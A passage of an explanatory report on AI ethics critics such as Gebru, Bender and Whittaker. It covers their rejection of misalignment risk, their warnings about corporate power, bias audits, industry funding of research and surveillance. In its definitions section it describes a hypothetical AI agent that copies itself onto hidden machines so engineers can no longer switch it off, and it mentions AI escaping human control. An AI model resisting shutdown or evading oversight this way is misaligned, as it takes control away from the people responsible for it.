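# AI ethics critics who reject misalignment risk and warn of corporate power

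## Two fears about AI, and the argument that links them

Some people fear that a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system will escape human control. Others fear how the executives, officials and generals who control such systems will use them, and on whom. Since the mid-2010s, a loose group of researchers and advocates, best known for work on bias, surveillance and labor, has warned about the second danger and treated talk of runaway AI as a distraction or a kind of advertising. The group includes Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Alex Hanna, Meredith Whittaker and the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organization in New York.

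Dismissing misalignment risk while warning of corporate power looks odd at first. AI that is too weak to threaten anyone by itself seems an unlikely source of dangerous power, and if it is strong enough to make its owners dangerous, critics need a reason to be so sure that it will never be dangerous without them.

Gebru gave both views in a single answer in November 2026, when Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asked her how AI had come to dominate the news. She said she keeps having to tell reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist." She interpreted billionaires' warnings about AI as a claim that it will bring utopia if they, "the good guys," control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does, which would make the warnings a bid for power. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview with Gebru from the month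 before, combines the same two views in its title. Gebru called claims of existential risk overblown and said that what is really going on is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to serve its own interests.

If AI reliably obeys, it will not run amok, and the person giving the orders is the one to fear. This argument would explain why critics reject misalignment risk but warn of corporate power. Whether they reason this way is much less obvious, and finding out requires distinguishing several ideas that public debate tends to confuse.

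### Four terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers or controllers intend. For example, a bank might want its chatbot to answer questions about mortgages and refuse to give tax advice. If the chatbot does both, it is aligned, whether or not the bank's aims are good.

Misalignment risk is the danger that a capable AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and cannot correct. For example, a company might tell an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction, to keep a payment service running whatever happens. The agent works out that engineers sometimes switch it off for maintenance, so it copies itself onto machines they don't know about. By the time somebody notices, the engineers can no longer switch it off. People inside the industry hold versions of this fear. In July 2026, staff from rival AI companies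 signed a joint statement that, as Fortune (2026) reported, singled out AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. The signers wanted the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, but they did not yet ask any company to slow down.

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI kills everyone. The best-known statement of it is a single sentence from May 2023, whose signers wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Existential risk is broader and includes permanent loss of human control, such as a world where people live in some comfort but can never again overrule the machines that run their governments.

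Much of the quarrel is over the word "existential." Gebru told Duran that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every single human, and AI could. Many of the critics use the word more broadly. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) notes that researchers in AI ethics also apply it to risks that threaten the existence of particular people or communities. In remarks reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker argues that low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe already face such threats, and that waiting for a danger that reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the threats to everyone else do not yet matter.

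Power concentration is a shift of economic, political or coercive power to a few companies, officials or states. For example, a police force that once needed hundreds of officers to follow suspects can put face recognition on every camera and track people across the whole city with a dozen officers. The chief then has to justify orders to fewer officers, and the company that runs the software can raise its price or cut off the city's access.

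### Alignment with whom?

The definition of alignment above mentions only developers and controllers. The public does not come into it, and a lot hangs on that.

A warehouse company might buy software to rank job applicants because its managers want people who will stay two years and won't ask to change shifts. The software detects in old personnel files that people with gaps in their work history tend to leave sooner, so it ranks such applicants lower. Turnover falls, as the managers wanted. But people who took a year off to nurse a parent or recover from an illness stop getting interviews at this warehouse and every other one that bought the product, and nobody tells them why. An engineer would find no bug, because the system is aligned with its owner's goals even though it harms many other people.

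In the summary of its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute claims that more than a decade of automated decisions in banking, hiring and criminal justice has given power to whoever deploys the systems, while the people they assess often cannot see them or contest the results. AI Now is an advocacy organization and generalizes freely, and its claim that AI "consistently" makes ordinary people's lives worse is sweeping. The weaker claim, that these systems favor whoever deploys them, needs very little proof, because employers buy the hiring software and vendors build what their customers pay for.

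If the managers had simply wanted the best packers, and the software had marked women down because most of the old files came from men, the system would have failed its owner as well as the applicants. The owner would then have a reason to get it fixed, and better engineering would help. In the first case, where the software did exactly what the managers wanted, better engineering would only make the filter more accurate, and the applicants would need an employment law or a union. The two cases can look identical from outside because in both, a qualified person doesn't get the job.

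Bristow and colleagues include this difficulty in their definition of alignment, which is the degree to which an AI system does what "we" want. They add that people disagree about what that is. An individual's wishes can clash with the group's. People who have had little all their lives may have learned to ask for little, so a system that satisfies their stated preferences can still serve them badly. Bristow and colleagues also think "misalignment" can be a euphemism for a biased decision about somebody's job or criminal record.

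So "alignment" can mean alignment with the controller's intentions or with the public interest, and a system can have either without the other. From here on, unqualified "alignment" means only the first, because the next argument depends on that sense.

### The easy-alignment argument

Writers outside the critics' circle have put forward versions of the following argument. Reduced to its steps, it goes like this:

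1. AI becomes very capable, able to do most of the work that armies, governments and companies now pay people to do.
2. AI does what its controllers intend. (This is the premise about alignment.)
3. AI replaces the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers now need.
4. Few people control the AI.
5. So those people, rather than the AI, are the main danger.

The political content is in premise 3. Rulers, even dictators, have always needed large numbers of people to work for them. Somebody who wants to cancel an election needs troops to hold the streets and clerks to process the orders, and those people can refuse, leak or stay at home. In Germany in 1920, a general strike helped bring down the Kapp Putsch, an attempted military coup, within days. If machines can do the work, a ruler has little to fear from a strike or from soldiers who refuse orders out of conscience.

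Premise 2 implies that the AI is not an independent threat and that it is a dependable tool for whoever controls it. A would-be dictator has no use for an army that ignores orders. The argument is therefore uncomfortable for anyone who works on alignment, because every improvement in obedience lowers misalignment risk but, if nothing else changes, makes a seizure of power easier.

It also shows why the two senses of alignment had to be distinguished. Suppose a general orders a fleet of drones to surround the parliament, and the drones refuse because their developers trained them to reject unlawful orders. Premise 2 has failed as far as the general is concerned, but most citizens would be glad. The drones are following their developers' intentions instead of the general's, which is reassuring only if one trusts the developers.

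Any of the premises could be false. AI might obey in ordinary use but disobey under pressure, and people would then face both dangers at once. A coup is a likely time for this, because a plotter who has replaced human staff with AI has nobody left to check what the AI is doing. Premise 4 could be false if capable systems spread widely or if law divides control of them among many parties. The conclusion is also stronger than the claim that a small group might use AI to take over a country, because it makes this the main danger. Some people accept that claim but also think alignment is hard, and they rank the two dangers about equally. The easy-alignment argument differs in holding that humans are the bigger worry *because* AI will obey.

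The argument is similar to the standard case for misalignment risk. Both assume that AI becomes very capable (premise 1), but they disagree about whether it does what its controllers intend (premise 2). In the misalignment case it does not, and it takes power for itself. Someone who rejects premise 1 can accept neither argument.

### Who the critics are

Most of the critics come from the fairness and accountability tradition, which includes research and advocacy on bias, labor, surveillance and corporate responsibility in AI. Its academic center is FAccT, a yearly conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do research outside the big companies, and Hanna, a sociologist, works there with her. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Whittaker, another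 former Google employee, co-founded AI Now and went on to lead the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

The critics include people outside computer science. *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, from the media-reform group Free Press, announced an open letter that Gebru signed alongside Safiya Noble of the Center on Race and Digital Justice and Free Press co-leader Jessica González. The signers complained that tech CEOs and their publicists had for too long defined how the press covers technology's risks. They also wrote as people who had themselves faced discrimination through the use of AI systems and technological surveillance by governments.

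These critics are easy to confuse with others who call extinction talk nonsense. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks fear of killer AI is baseless, and concludes that governments should let companies build as fast as they can. His 2023 manifesto argued for using AI in every possible sphere of life, and Gebru and Hanna devoted a podcast episode to criticizing it. Bristow and colleagues list accelerationists, who want faster AI development, and startup investors as separate camps from both the ethics researchers and the people who fear misalignment.

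The quickest way to tell a critic from an accelerationist is by what each wants from the state. An accelerationist investor wants regulators to go away, and the critics want close to the opposite. Gebru told Democracy Now! that tech leaders lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. AI Now accuses the industry of deliberately presenting regulation as the enemy of innovation. Asked about the state of American science in *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana 2026), Gebru called her own field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said that research incentives should come from somewhere other than corporations or the military.

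In this report, "the critics" are people who reject misalignment risk, or give it very little weight, and also warn about concentrated power. They are not an organized group with an agreed program. Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting everyone into "ethics" and "safety" camps misdescribes many people. Plenty of bias researchers have no settled view about extinction, and some take it seriously.

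### Two hypotheses

The critics may hold both views because they accept something like the easy-alignment argument, perhaps without spelling it out, and fear the people who control AI because they expect it to obey those people. Or they may have come to distrust those people independently of that argument, by studying surveillance, labor and market control, and would distrust them whatever AI turned out to be able to do.

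Critics can reject misalignment risk for different reasons. Bristow and colleagues think the whole dispute may stem from disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and they report that the ethics side generally considers such an outcome "of negligible probability, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future." A critic might believe this because they think developers can reliably align AI, or because they think AI won't be capable enough to escape human control. The easy-alignment argument requires the first reason.

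Much of what the critics say sounds more like the toy. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that companies' warnings about their own products belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) has a section on "the AGI mythology." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to match people across most kinds of intellectual work. AI Now treats the promise of it as a sales pitch to investors that also makes the industry's plans look inevitable. In *Artificial Power*, the institute writes that its case against the industry holds "whether or not the technology even works well, on its own terms." An argument that holds even if the technology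 fails cannot depend on premise 1. This supports the hypothesis of separate routes, though it is one organization's position from mid-2025, and AI has become far more capable since.

The same document also shows why the answer may not be simple. AI Now accuses what it calls tech oligarchs of breaking apart the US federal government and redesigning jobs to devalue human labor, "using AI as the justification." This is close to premise 3, in which AI replaces officials and workers, except that here the software can serve as an excuse for removing them even if it does their jobs badly. A critic could therefore accept premises 3 and 4 in some form while rejecting premise 1 and having no opinion on premise 2.

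The two hypotheses also differ in what would count against the critics. If their fear of concentrated power depends on AI obeying its developers, evidence of AI systems defying their developers damages both that fear and the critics' rejection of misalignment risk. If it depends on who owns the computers, who watches whom and who sets the terms of work, the critics could be badly wrong about misalignment and still be right about power.

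## 2016 to 2021: from biased systems to the companies that build them

The critics' distrust of AI companies grew out of work on a narrower problem, software that makes more mistakes about some people than others. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that software for predicting which defendants would reoffend was biased against Black people. The same year, computer scientists had a popular language tool complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to," and it returned "homemaker."

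The best-known study of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold them to other businesses. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru worked at Microsoft, one of the companies they audited.

In two existing sets of test photographs, about 80 percent or more of the people had lighter skin, so a product could do badly on everyone else and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves.

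Overall, the products were right 88 to 94 percent of the time. The share of people they got wrong looks very different once sex and skin type are separated:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Differences in photo quality could have produced this gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. So the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and skin types varied widely. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

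The cause is less clear. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that skin color went along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data. Later experiments, which *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) summarizes, found that skin type by itself had little effect. People often misremember *Gender Shades* as a study of face recognition, which is the separate task of matching a face to a particular person.

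*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos, neither of which the original study had named, got 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women wrong. The comparison suggests that public embarrassment works, at least on the companies named. It is weaker evidence that the products improved in ordinary use, since the retest used the same 1,270 faces.

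### When a better system is worse

*Gender Shades* found the kind of fault that a system's owner wants to fix. Microsoft did not want to sell a product that failed on one darker-skinned woman in five, just as an employer does not want hiring software that overlooks good packers because they are women. Some researchers began to ask about systems without such faults.

In the Nature essay *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair* (2020), Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued that "fair" and "good" were such broad words that any system could be made to fit them, and proposed asking how AI shifts power. Police forces, marketers and hospitals use AI to decide who looks like a criminal or who gets treatment. Researchers mostly work on giving these decision makers more accurate information. Very few work for the people subject to the decisions, who might want to inspect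 a system, contest its results or get rid of it. Kalluri's example of this neglected work was Our Data Bodies, which helps people protect their personal data when they deal with American housing and child-protection agencies. Kalluri concluded that "an indifferent field serves the powerful," as quoted in Nature's summary of the essay.

Face recognition shows what she had in mind. Suppose police film a protest march and run the footage through software that often misidentifies darker-skinned women. Some of these women may be arrested for things other people did. If the vendor then fixes the software so that it identifies everybody equally well, the mistaken arrests stop, but the police now have a complete list of who marched. *Gender Shades* made part of this point. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that police face recognition networks already covered at least 117 million Americans, and that African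 Americans were more likely than others to be the subject of a search. They also wrote that accountability should include consent and redress, which their paper did not try to provide.

Accuracy still matters, because a better classifier prevents some wrongful arrests. The case for it is even stronger in medicine, where patients with dark skin want software that checks moles for cancer to work as well for them as for anyone else. But whether a more accurate system helps the people it judges depends on who uses it and for what, which is why Kalluri asked about power first.

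In both her argument and the easy-alignment argument, the danger comes from a system that does what its owner wants. But hers requires nothing more advanced than cameras and a good classifier, and she did not predict whether highly capable AI would obey anyone.

### Google's employees and Google's critics

In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology, and the letter also asked it to promise never to build technology for war. Whittaker, who worked at Google then, took part in the protests. The employees objected to working for the Pentagon rather than to the software's error rates, and flawless software would have troubled them more.

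Google announced that June that it would let the contract lapse, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, a pledge it dropped in February 2025. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the company also responded to concern about its military work by setting up an outside advisory council, which it disbanded after a scandal over one of the proposed members.

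The next fight was over a research paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It is about language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn to predict words from huge amounts of text. Most of the paper discusses the burdens of building ever larger models and who bears them, though its title became famous as an insult, which critics later used against claims about extinction.

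Some of those harms are environmental. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that one elaborate training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Researchers at Google later calculated that this estimate was many times too high. Bender and colleagues' argument about who bears the harm still holds with a smaller figure. People in the Maldives, whose islands may be under water by 2100, bear some of the climate damage from English language models, and nobody was building comparable models for their language, Dhivehi.

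Bender and colleagues also argued that the web text used to train the models was not representative just because there was more of it than anyone could read. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men. Another company's filter removed any page that contained one of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which probably excluded many pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other. A model trained on old text can also preserve attitudes that a social movement has since changed, a problem Bender and colleagues called "value-lock." They proposed that developers budget for documenting their data and collect no more than that budget covers.

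Bender and colleagues also claimed that language models do not understand language. They argued that the models have access only to the form of words, not their meaning, and that people mistake fluency for understanding. They warned that chasing higher test scores with bigger models might lead research "down the garden path." This part of their argument has held up worst as a forecast of what such models could do. Language models have since become useful for a great many tasks, largely because companies made them bigger. The points about data and about who is harmed do not depend on this part of the argument.

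The paper's contents would not have surprised a specialist in 2020, but Gebru, who was then co-leading Google's AI ethics research team, lost her job over it. According to the account that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, sent to staff, the authors submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, and reviewers found that it ignored relevant work, including work on making large models more efficient and less biased. By the same account, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone management had consulted, and Google accepted her resignation.

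Gebru says that she never resigned. She says managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it, and would not properly explain what was wrong with it. She asked for an explanation and said that without one she would agree on a leaving date after her vacation. Google cut off her access while she was away. *Stochastic Parrots*, published in Science for the People, a magazine of politically active scientists, states as fact that Google fired her nine days before the conference accepted the paper, for refusing to remove her name.

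Whether Gebru resigned matters more for employment law than for the question of corporate power, because in both versions managers at Google wanted the company's name off a paper criticizing large language models, which it was building. The published byline has four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell," a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru and whom Google fired in February 2021. In the slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) credits three more colleagues who are not on the byline.

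Abdalla and Abdalla also point to leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and made them consult policy and public relations staff before writing on certain topics, so the dispute may reflect more than bad management. Yet in 2018 Gebru had published embarrassing numbers about Microsoft's product from a Microsoft email address, and no such rupture followed. Companies evidently differ in what they tolerate, and perhaps they tolerate less when the criticism concerns a product they expect to be important to their business.

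In December 2021 Gebru launched DAIR with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford and Rockefeller foundations and other donors, as Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* reported. She said that even while working at Google, she had found it easier to change the company's policies through outside pressure. Foundations have their own interests too, and Gebru planned to find another donor if DAIR's work annoyed one of them.

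### Does industry money shape AI research?

Whittaker (2021) argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that the celebrated advances in AI owed less to new scientific ideas than to data and computing power held by a few companies. Academics needed both to do this kind of research, so the companies gained influence over which questions got studied and what the public could learn about AI. She compared the companies to the American military during the Cold War, which paid for much of university science and made life hard for dissenters. Her modern examples included company-sponsored doctorates, tech offices on campus and a partnership in which Amazon helped the National Science Foundation pay for research on fairness.

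Whittaker was especially critical of her own field. She wrote that companies neutralize criticism partly by funding "their weakest critics," the people who discuss AI ethics in the abstract and take the industry's present shape as a given. She also attacked "fairness fixits," which present discrimination as buggy code and so make engineers the judges of it. By that standard, even the quick repairs after *Gender Shades* were a mixed success, because they let three companies show that they had dealt with bias without giving outsiders a say in how customers used the products.

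Shah (2025), an engineer, later objected in a blog post also called *The steep cost of capture* that the product most people associate with language models came from OpenAI, a newcomer, and that other startups followed. He added that putting more computing power into old methods had worked remarkably well, which makes it harder to call the companies' approach a diversion from better science. Both points are fair, but they weaken the idea that established companies shut out newcomers more than the claim about universities. Shah accepts that academics still depend on the industry's goodwill.

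Several groups have tried to measure that dependence. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, whose work the AI Now Institute cites alongside Whittaker's, published the broadest set of figures in the journal Science in 2023. They tracked where people with new AI doctorates went, who wrote conference papers, who built the biggest models and who held the record on 20 standard tests:

| | Earlier | Later |
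|---|---|---|
| New North American AI PhDs going to industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Test records held by industry, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

These numbers strongly support Whittaker's point about dependence. In 2021 a university could still write papers, but it could rarely build the largest systems. The record-holding figure slightly overstates industry's dominance because it counts joint projects between companies and universities as industry. The three authors also credited companies with free tools that academics use every day, but they worried that outsiders would lose the ability to check commercial systems or build alternatives. *Gender Shades* had needed only 1,270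 photographs and products that anyone could try, but researchers cannot run an equivalent test on a company's model without access to it.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for funding from large technology companies in the published CVs and web pages of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had at some point received a grant or award from such a company. Among those who had published at least one paper on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58 percent). It rises to 32 of 33 if internships, consulting and student fellowships are included.

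The last number is startling but needs qualifying. Another 16 ethics researchers had not published enough information to classify, so the 32 are about two-thirds of the whole group. A summer internship during a doctorate is also weak grounds for suspecting someone ten years later. And according to the paper's own tables, 48 of 83 professors working on any kind of AI had taken company money, practically the same rate as among those writing about ethics. The companies may have been funding AI research in general, including ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they cannot prove an intention to influence anyone. They also found that Google had sponsored FAccT, the critics' own conference, in each of its first three years.

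For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They went through more than 3,500 sentences and marked what each one presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96 papers, efficiency in 84, and justice and autonomy in none. Only 15 papers explained how the work met a social need, and only two mentioned that it might do harm.

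Over the same decade, the share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24 to 55 percent. The paper also reports that ties to the biggest tech companies tripled to 66 percent, but it describes that figure in one place as a share of company-linked papers and in another as a share of all papers. Birhane and colleagues concluded that the field defines its values in ways that generally support centralizing power. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. Two people marking the same paper agreed only moderately on which values it contained, and a value like efficiency could also help a small laboratory with little money. The rise in corporate authors also doesn't show whether companies changed researchers' priorities, since they may have hired people who already cared most about performance. Kalluri was also testing a thesis she had argued in Nature the year before.

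Researchers have since measured the movement of AI researchers into companies more than the effect of funding on research. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* used a large database of publications to show that young, highly cited scholars were the most likely to leave for companies, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterward. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes a related shift from open publication toward patents as young researchers join large firms. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended Birhane's approach by using software to label abstracts, though Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labeling and found that it missed the subtler values. The 2025 paper lists the link between values and funding sources, which matters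 most to Whittaker's theory, as a question for future work.

The industry's hold on the people and equipment of AI research is among the best-documented points in this dispute. Company money plausibly distorts the questions academics ask, as tobacco money often did in medicine, but for AI the evidence still consists mostly of records of who took money and who left.

### Before the extinction debate

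The change of subject was explicit by the spring of 2021, when MIT Technology Review published *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power* (Hao, 2021), an interview with Kate Crawford, who had founded AI Now with Whittaker. Crawford was tired of conversations about ethical principles and wanted to look at "who's running the levers of these systems." She also said that AI was neither artificial nor intelligent.

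The critics had made their case against the companies by the end of 2021, more than a year before the extinction statement of May 2023, so their concern with corporate power did not begin as a reply to it. Their arguments in these years rest on face recognition, a drone contract, a disputed firing and the funding of universities, and none depends on whether a very capable AI would obey. The dates still leave some doubt about the critics' reasons, because Gebru was already arguing with Elon Musk about AI and existential risk in 2015. The critics therefore knew of that fear long before the public did, and people can come to hold an old belief for a new reason.

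## From 2019: surveillance and labor as sources of power

From about 2019, the critics focused increasingly on what companies and governments gain by using AI on people, even when the software treats everyone alike. They argue that AI grew out of the tracking of internet users and makes far more tracking worthwhile. They also argue that it strengthens employers against their workers, including those who help make AI.

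### From advertising to AI

Whittaker begins her history of surveillance in the 1990s. In a 2024 speech, she blamed the Clinton administration for deciding not to restrict companies' collection of personal data online and for endorsing advertising as the internet's business model. Advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to buy, so companies had a reason to learn as much as they could about everyone. The biggest sites collected the most data and earned the most money, until a few of them owned vast stores of personal data and the computers to process it.

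A 2012 paper showed that methods from the 1980s could recognize images far better with much more data and computing power. Whittaker credits the AI boom to these resources rather than to new ideas, and points out that the companies built on tracking people already had both.

She also argues that AI extends the advertising business it came from. No company can pay people to look through billions of photographs and messages, but software can sort them all and guess things users never disclosed, such as a pregnancy or a debt. Companies can use those guesses to sell more advertising, which gives them a reason to collect even more data.

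This history is weakest at its turning point, the 2012 system. Three people at the University of Toronto built it and trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Their pictures came from ImageNet, a collection that university researchers had gathered from the web, not from an advertising company's files on its users. Chatbots also learn mainly from web pages, books and computer code, and OpenAI had no advertising business when it built ChatGPT. It is fairer to say that advertising paid for much of modern AI. Google, which earned most of its money from ads, bought the Toronto group's startup in 2013 and later funded much of the research behind language models.

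Whittaker has a stronger case when she argues that AI extends surveillance. In June 2026 she described AI agents that need access to people's messages, calendars and credit cards as surveillance infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. To arrange dinner with a friend, for example, an agent has to read the user's messages with that friend, check the user's calendar and pay the deposit. Signal's encryption stops anyone from reading messages in transit, but it can't hide them from software on the recipient's phone. The agent can therefore read the friend's messages, and may send them to a company's servers, without the friend's consent.

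Whittaker runs Signal, so she has an interest in people worrying about privacy, but the mechanism she describes is real. Many users will still think that having a table booked for them is worth the loss of privacy, and for many of them it may be. Signal also shows that her argument doesn't apply to all AI. As she told the AI Now Institute in 2026, the app uses a small model to find and blur faces in photographs of crowds. The model runs entirely on the user's phone.

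The argument does not depend on the technology being highly capable. An advertising system can be wrong about most people and still make money, as long as it does better than showing ads at random.

### How much computer vision research is surveillance?

In 2025 Nature published the largest attempt so far to trace surveillance back to AI research. The study had first appeared as a preprint, *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023). Its lead author, Pratyusha Kalluri, had urged researchers in 2020 to ask how AI shifts power. Her team collected more than 19,000 papers from the main computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, along with more than 23,000 patents that cited them.

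Six people then closely read 100 of the papers and 100 patents that cited them, all from papers published since 2010. For each document they recorded the most specific kind of personal data that the technology could extract:

| | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Homes, offices, streets and other human spaces | 18% | 16% |
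| Other personal data | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

Ninety percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents involved data about people. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which reproduces the publisher's press release, gives the same figures for the Nature version. None of the 200 documents described a system that guaranteed the data would stay with the person it was about. The readers also found that authors often avoided mentioning people. One paper included a note that "objects" would refer to human body parts as well as things.

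Kalluri and colleagues used software to search the patents in the rest of the collection for 57 words and phrases, and counted any patent that contained at least one of them as a surveillance patent. Among papers that led to patents, the share that led to at least one surveillance patent rose from half in the 1990s to 79 percent in the 2010s, and the number of papers that did so grew more than fivefold.

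The keyword counts are less reliable than the close reading. The list includes "prison" and "facial recognition," but also "ad," "hand," "office," "friend" and "recommend." The team checked ten patents for each word before keeping it, but the search could still count a patent for a robot hand as surveillance, and longer patents are more likely to contain one of the words. The team calls its counts lower bounds because it could search only the abstracts of some patents, but wrongly counted patents could still make the totals too high.

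Even the close reading covered only papers that patents had cited. These are more likely than other papers to have a commercial use, so the 90 percent figure doesn't describe computer vision as a whole. The figure also depends on a very broad idea of surveillance, which includes a driverless car detecting pedestrians to avoid hitting them and Signal finding faces in order to blur them.

Researchers at CSET, a security and technology center at Georgetown University, used a much narrower definition and found a much smaller share. They looked for tasks such as face recognition and crowd counting in English-language papers from 2015 to 2019, and found that between 5 and 8 percent of computer vision research concerned visual surveillance. China's share was about 6 percent. The most common tasks were general ones that could improve many kinds of products.

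Both results can be right, because software that labels the furniture in a photograph of someone's living room counts under Kalluri's definition but not under CSET's. Together they suggest that few researchers set out to build surveillance tools, but that companies and governments can use much ordinary research for that purpose. Discouraging a few disreputable laboratories would therefore probably not stop surveillance. The results also do not show that most computer vision research is for spying.

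### Armies and immigration officers

Whittaker worries most about military use. The US has sometimes killed people in drone strikes without knowing their names, because their movements and contacts resembled those of militants. She compares this to advertising, which also selects people because their data resembles other people's, though a badly targeted ad does no harm.

Her main example was Lavender, an Israeli system that the magazine +972 described in April 2024. According to the magazine's sources in the army, Lavender scored people in Gaza on their resemblance to known militants and marked tens of thousands as possible targets. Officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name, though they knew the system was wrong roughly one time in ten. The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

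Whittaker had no direct evidence about Lavender, but she reasoned that a system like it almost certainly depended on American cloud companies, since so few organizations could store and process that much data. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit kept recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's own review supported parts of the story, and in September the company cut off some of the storage and AI services that the unit was using.

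The best-documented recent case in the United States is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers point a phone at someone's face and search government photographs for a match. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 and later published a Department of Homeland Security document stating that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government keeps the new photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026, alleging that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

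404 Media reported that officers scanned one detained woman twice and got two different names, both wrong. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, said ICE officials had told his committee that officers could treat a match as definitive and ignore a birth certificate. If so, a misidentified citizen may spend days in detention trying to disprove the match, while the officer faces little consequence for the error.

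Mobile Fortify also complicates Whittaker's history, because the government took many of the photographs itself when travelers crossed the border. The advertising business supplies other data. ICE has bought phone location records from brokers, who got them from ordinary apps.

Governments spied on people without AI. The East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, one for about every 180 inhabitants, and even more informants. The AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power* acknowledges that abuses in immigration enforcement were common "even before AI is in the mix." Deleting the app would not end the raids, and a privacy law or a different government might do more good than any change to the software.

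AI lets a government spy with far fewer people. The easy-alignment argument also depends on machines replacing a ruler's staff, but it assumes the machines do the work well. A government that wants to make people afraid of attending a protest can do that with software that is often wrong.

### The people behind the software

ImageNet's photographs had to be labeled before they could be used for training. Its creators paid tens of thousands of people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small tasks for very low pay. AI companies have depended on this kind of work ever since, and their customers rarely hear about the people who do it.

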